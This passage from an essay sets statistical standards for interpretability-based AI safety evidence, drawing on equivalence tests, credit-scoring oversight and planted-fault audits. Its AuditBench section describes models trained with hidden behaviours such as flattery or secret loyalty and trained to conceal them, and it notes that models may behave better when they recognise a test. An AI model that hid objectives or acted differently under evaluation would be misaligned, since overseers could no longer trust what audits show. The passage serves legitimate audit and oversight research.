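An equivalence test puts the burden on the provider. The lender states a margin, which is the largest influence that would be too small to matter, and has to show that the true value lies inside it. If the margin is 0.02, the lender needs a one-sided 95% upper limit below 0.02. The actual limit is

$$0.01 + 1.645 \times 0.01 = 0.026$$

so the data do not support the claim. They don't show that postcode matters either, since they are also compatible with an attribution of zero.

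To pass with the same estimate, the lender would need to reduce the standard error to about 0.006, which requires about 2.7 (1.645²) times the original sample. If the true value is 0.01, a new sample of that size would have only an even chance of passing, as with the ranking tests. An 80% chance requires about 6.2 times the original sample.

Postcode could also lower scores on average, so the full procedure uses two one-sided tests and checks the lower limit as well. Here that limit is −0.006, which is above −0.02. The engineers' guide recommends a slightly stricter rule, in which the whole two-sided 95% interval must lie inside the margin. Meeting this rule would take 3.8 times the original sample.

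*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, gives the tightest margin the data support instead of choosing one. For the lender, that would be 0.026. The analyst can't pick a margin to suit the result, but the supervisor still has to decide whether 0.026 is small enough. The study had more than 11,000 paired trials, so an effect far too small to matter could have been statistically significant in an ordinary test.

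Medicine has long used margins to compare treatments. Regulators generally accept a generic drug as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for its absorption relative to the original drug lies between 80% and 125%. A non-inferiority trial tests only whether a treatment is not worse than another by more than a set margin. *Non-Inferiority and Equivalence Tests in A Sequential Multiple-Assignment Randomized Trial (SMART)* (2017) works through a weight-loss example with a margin of 5.62 pounds and calls the choice of margin the most critical and challenging step. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes non-inferiority margins in its template for arguing that an AI system is at least as safe as another.

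The lender's supervisor could choose a margin by working out how many decisions it might affect. If 4% of applicants score within 0.02 of the cut-off, changing everyone's score by up to 0.02 could reverse at most 4% of decisions. The supervisor might accept that for a credit card with a low limit but not for a mortgage.

### When the attribution does not measure the harm

The lender could pass the test and still treat people very differently by postcode. Suppose postcode adds 0.20 to the scores of half the applicants and subtracts 0.18 from the rest. The average attribution is 0.01, and a sample of 361 applicants gives a standard error of 0.01. With 1,444 applicants, the standard error falls to 0.005 and the upper limit to 0.018, which is low enough to pass. The average is small only because opposite effects cancel, as they did in the bicycle-hire forecast.

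Testing each applicant's attribution separately would expose this problem but would miss some others. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that an attribution of zero does not show that changing the feature would leave the output unchanged. The model might also get the same information from a feature that correlates with postcode.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, draws a parallel with surrogate endpoints in medicine, such as a blood test that stands in for survival. A surrogate supports a claim about survival only if it predicts survival in the patients the claim is about. An attribution would likewise need to predict the harm in the model being reviewed.

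Kaur also gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. On 4 of 328 test prompts, the model gave a response that evaluators judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.3% to 3.1%. But the model answered each prompt five times, and the card doesn't include the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so the interval doesn't measure how often users would receive a harmful response.

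### Eight requirements

Research on explanations suggests eight requirements for an explanation that a provider offers as evidence of safety. None of the works in the table proposes the full set. "Synthesis" marks a requirement that extends their findings, or a practice from another field, to safety evidence.

| Requirement | What it would catch | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|
| A stated claim, estimand and margin | A precise answer to the wrong question | *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* and Bilodeau and colleagues for the claim and estimand; synthesis for the margin |
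| Intervals that cover every relevant source of error | An interval that is narrow because the analyst held most things fixed | *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* |
| Correction for multiple comparisons | A chance result picked out of many | *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*; Goldwasser and Hooker, for rankings |
| A computational null | A pattern that also appears in networks without the mechanism | *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* |
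| Planted faults | A method that would have missed the problem | Kaur, for red-team tests; synthesis for explanations |
| Reference data chosen by the auditor | A comparison group that hides a feature's role | Synthesis |
| A plan fixed in advance | A search for a convenient model or explanation | Chou and colleagues; Sharma and colleagues |
| A direct behavioural check | A plausible account that doesn't match what the model does | Bilodeau and colleagues |

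Not every requirement applies to every claim. If a provider says it has found the mechanism that makes its model refuse dangerous requests, the auditor mainly needs a computational null, to see whether the same method would also report such a mechanism in a random network. If the provider says it looked for deception and found none, the auditor needs planted faults, to see whether the method would have detected deception if it were there. Random networks can't show this, because a method that never finds anything would pass that test perfectly.

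Multiple comparisons also work differently for claims of absence. Suppose a provider calculates postcode's attribution in 20 ways, and the true value is exactly at the margin each time, so that each test has a 5% chance of wrongly passing. If the tests are independent and the provider may report any one of them, it has a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong pass that could mislead the auditor. If it has to pass all 20, the chance of a wrong pass is at most 5% and no correction is necessary, but an honest provider needs more data to pass them all.

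The second requirement resembles existing practice in food safety. In its 2018 guidance on uncertainty, the European Food Safety Authority asks assessors to identify the sources of uncertainty in an assessment and describe their combined effect on the conclusion, in numbers as far as possible. They must still describe any uncertainty they can't quantify. A lender following this approach would give its interval for sampling error and state separately how far the result moved with other reference data or another explainer. It would not need to combine these into a single interval.

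### Measuring the detection rate with planted faults

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the largest published test of this kind, *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and then trained them not to disclose it. An AI investigator questioned each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

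The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, in which a second model wrote many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed the model's internals did less well overall, and steering the model towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%. Some tools produced useful evidence that the investigator ignored or misread. The detection rate therefore measures the whole procedure, including whoever interprets the results, not just the tool.

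Kaur's method for red-team tests shows what a clean result from such a procedure would be worth. If it flags a share *q*₁ of unsafe models and *q*₀ of safe ones, then a clean result multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

$$\Lambda = \frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}$$

Suppose the procedure flags 58% of models with a hidden fault and 5% of safe models. A clean result would then multiply the odds of a hidden fault by 0.42/0.95, or about 0.44, which would lower a 10% probability to about 4.7%. With the 35.5% detection rate of ordinary chat and the same 5% false-positive rate, the probability would fall only to about 7%.

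The strength of a clean result depends on how often the procedure flags safe models as well as how often it flags unsafe ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a procedure that flags 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones can cut the odds that a model is unsafe ninefold with a single clean result. If it flagged 85% of safe models too, a clean result would cut those odds by only a third. AuditBench cannot be used to measure how often a procedure flags safe models, because every model in it has a hidden behaviour and the investigator always has to guess. To measure this, an auditor would need to include unaltered models and allow the answer "nothing found".

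Kaur also bases the required strength of evidence on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, and the initial odds are even, the factor has to reach 0.01. At rates of 58% and 5%, reaching it would take six independent clean audits. But repeats of one method are not independent, because they tend to miss the same faults. Using chat alone, the AuditBench investigator found a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. When it could also read transcripts from an automated testing tool, it found the animal welfare behaviour in 37 runs and the deference in 41. Two different methods may therefore provide stronger evidence than many repeats of one.

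The same dependence widens the confidence interval for a detection rate. AuditBench has 16 runs for each of 56 models, or 896 in total. If all the runs were independent, the interval would be about ±3 percentage points around 58%. If results for the same model had a correlation of 0.5, the 896 runs would carry about as much information as 105 independent ones, and the interval would be about ±9 points.

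The investigator's success rate also depends heavily on how the trainer plants a fault. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in 83% to 87% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The overall figure of 58% implies a success rate of about 31% on models that had learned from example conversations. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that the more often a model with a planted bias in medical decisions openly used that bias in its chain of thought, the more often an auditor found it without access to the model's internals (a correlation of 0.79). A provider that chose its own planted faults could therefore choose ones that are easy to find, so the auditor should choose the faults and keep them secret.

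### Planted faults and ordinary behaviour

A detection rate measured on planted faults, even if measured well, may not apply to faults that arise by accident. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations on behaviour that nobody had planted. An AI agent read a transcript from a language model and predicted whether a given change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. In some trials the agent could also use one of three tools, including sparse autoencoders, that describe the model's internal activity. All three tools had helped auditors find planted faults, but none improved the agent's predictions.

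The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. For prompt changes that did affect behaviour, one tool's descriptions explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. Karvonen and colleagues also cite work by Hase and Potts on a training method meant to make models' explanations more faithful. The method gained 35 percentage points on tests with planted hints, but only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions.

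Karvonen and colleagues determined the study's correct answers by checking the model's behaviour directly. They changed the prompt, ran the model again and counted responses. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", although the code didn't use them as a maximum and minimum. When the inputs were named "a" and "b", it made the error in 1 of 30 responses. The 95% intervals for the error rates, about 69% to 96% and 0% to 17%, are far apart, so the names clearly affected how often the model made the error.

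A full investigation of 5 to 15 such experiments cost $1 to $2. Karvonen and colleagues relied only on the measured outcomes, because the written explanations were often convincing but probably incomplete. An auditor could apply the same rule to a provider's explanation by deriving a prediction from it and testing that prediction.

### Choosing tools for the feared misconduct

A supervisor who can examine only part of a model has to choose which part. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) studied this choice using records of about 300,000 newly opened US credit cards. In their simulation, the lender wants accurate scores from 518 variables. The regulator also wants a smaller gap between majority and minority applicants, but it sees only a five-variable regression that summarises the scores. It can require particular values for the regression's coefficients.

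The regulator can use what Blattner and colleagues call an agnostic explainer, which is made from the variables that best summarise credit risk in general. It can instead use a targeted explainer, made from the variables that best predict whether an applicant belongs to a minority.

| Lender's model | Gap in approvals (points) | Gap in average score (points) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
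| Complex, no constraint | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Simple, five variables | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Complex, agnostic explainer | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted explainer | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |

The targeted explainer removed the approval gap with almost no extra loss of accuracy, but it reduced the gap in scores only from 4.6 points to 4.0. The approval figures are based on a lender that accepts anyone with at least an 85% predicted chance of repaying, so a gap could reappear at another cut-off. The simulated lender also had no incentive to preserve the gap. A lender that profited from it might look for ways to preserve it that five coefficients would not show.

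The principle still applies to attributions. An auditor who fears discrimination by postcode learns little from a chart of the features that matter most overall, and should compare how the model treats people in different areas. The principle is harder to apply to a frontier model, because reviewers may not know what misconduct to look for. In Blattner and colleagues' theory, oversight through a summary works best when the difference between what the provider wants and what the regulator wants is easy to describe, which is not the case for a hidden objective that nobody has thought of.

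### Cost, secrecy and gaming

Most of the requirements take little work to meet for an explanation of an existing model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that researchers can reuse saved activations to measure uncertainty, and that several of its controls take no more than one run of the network. Planting faults takes more work. For each hidden behaviour, AuditBench used either 6,000 conversations or 40,000 synthetic documents, followed by further training to discourage the model from confessing. Doing this for a frontier model would be a substantial project, though the developer could reuse the altered models in later audits. Under the food safety guidance, routine assessments can follow a standard procedure without a new uncertainty analysis each time. A supervisor could similarly set simple rules for ordinary credit models and keep the full list of requirements for systems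 that could do serious harm.

A provider can publish its claim, margin, sample size, interval and detection rate without revealing its model or its customers' records, which weakens the objection that these standards would compromise secrecy. Few developers publish these details. Kaur reviewed nine public safety documents for frontier models and found only one result with an exact count of both harmful outcomes and trials. Cotra argues that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or refute. Some secrecy also helps the auditor, such as keeping questions hidden in audits of decisions.

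Gaming is harder to prevent. *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026) argues that the measurements used in AI oversight are subject to the same competitive pressures as the AI they assess. If the margin for postcode's influence is 0.02, providers have a reason to aim for 0.019, perhaps by moving that influence to a correlated feature. A fixed threshold for circuit overlap, such as 0.8, would create the same incentive.

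Using several measures limits gaming but doesn't eliminate it. In their wildfire study, Chou and colleagues also edited trained models directly to change the estimated share of risk due to climate change. When the edited model had to pass only one accuracy check, they could push the estimate down to an absurd −1,530%. With four further checks, the estimates still ranged from 4% to 100%, so a company could have chosen almost any plausible answer.

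Precise numbers can also make weak evidence look strong. Kaur notes that no rescoring or reformatting of a result can add information about a model's safety. An expert who tries 100 attacks on a model, basing each on the response to the last, has completed one trial of a method, not 100 independent trials, so a sample size of 100 would be misleading. The best protection is to state the limits in the claim itself. "Postcode's average attribution is below 0.02 when the reference data are accepted applicants" is less impressive than "Postcode has little influence", but it is less likely to make readers overconfident because they can see the limits of what was measured.

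### Using interpretable models instead

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would avoid many of these problems by using models that don't need separate explanations. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), she argued that an explanation of a complex model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. She also argued that for structured data with meaningful features, simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones. One of her examples is a short list of rules that uses only age, sex and earlier offences and predicts rearrest about as well as the commercial COMPAS tool.

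Rudin's case for interpretable models is strong in credit, insurance and criminal justice. A supervisor could read directly from the model how it uses postcode, without sampling error or a choice of reference data. Blattner and colleagues object that requiring simple models can leave both sides worse off. In their data, the simple model had an 18% higher prediction error than the unconstrained one and a larger approval gap than either regulated complex model. But their simple model was a linear regression on five variables, and Rudin's approach allows more flexible models that are still readable. Their result is therefore stronger evidence against one very strict rule than against interpretable models in general.

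A provider could still choose a convenient model from many equally accurate simple ones, so a plan fixed in advance would remain useful. More importantly, nobody has a readable model that can do the work of a frontier coding agent. Rudin's argument is a reason to use such systems less in high-stakes decisions, but it does not give a reviewer a way to assess one already in use.

### Relying on behavioural tests alone

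An auditor might skip explanations if direct tests are more reliable, and much of the evidence favours doing so. Querying a model can answer questions that attributions can't, and the best tools in AuditBench used only the model's inputs and outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) discusses audits of this kind, which might test whether a decision changes when only the applicant's race does. It also notes that these audits make it difficult to understand a system as a whole and don't show how to fix one that breaks the rules.

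The most serious drawback for safety is that some harms are too rare for tests to find. If 520 prompts produce no harmful responses, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. That rate may be acceptable for mild rudeness but not for help with a weapon. A model that causes harm once in 10,000 prompts would pass this test 95% of the time, and reducing its chance of passing to 5% would take about 30,000 prompts. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) adds that evaluations cannot establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities. A model that recognises the test may also behave better than usual.

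An explanation can help an auditor decide where to test. Suppose a circuit suggests that a certain phrase triggers the harmful behaviour, and the phrase does trigger it half the time. Five independent trials with that phrase would then have about a 97% chance of producing the behaviour at least once. The evidence would come from the trials, but without the explanation the auditor might never have tried the phrase.

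### Leads and proof

That example fits a more modest position, in which explanations provide leads but never proof. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its standards because such work is meant to suggest hypotheses. A researcher who notices an odd neuron does not need a confidence interval or a comparison with a random network to justify a closer look. If the lead is wrong, the researcher mainly loses the time spent checking it.

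The position also fits the difference between finding a fault and showing that there isn't one. When an explanation leads to a harmful response that reviewers can reproduce, the response proves the fault, whether or not the explanation was right. But there may be no such response to observe when an explanation suggests that a model is safe. The provider is then using the explanation itself as proof, even if the provider calls it something else, so the stricter requirements should apply.

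Reviewers may need explanations as evidence when a model recognises that it is being tested. For example, a measurement of how strongly the model internally represents that it is being tested, checked against random directions, can legitimately change how much weight a good result deserves. A rule that explanations may only serve as leads for further investigation would be simpler, but it would discard this evidence. The rule would do much less harm in ordinary audits, where the auditor can usually test the behaviour directly.

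An auditor still has to test leads on new cases. If they search 1,000 refused applications and notice that one postcode stands out, those same applications will seem to confirm the pattern even if it arose by chance.
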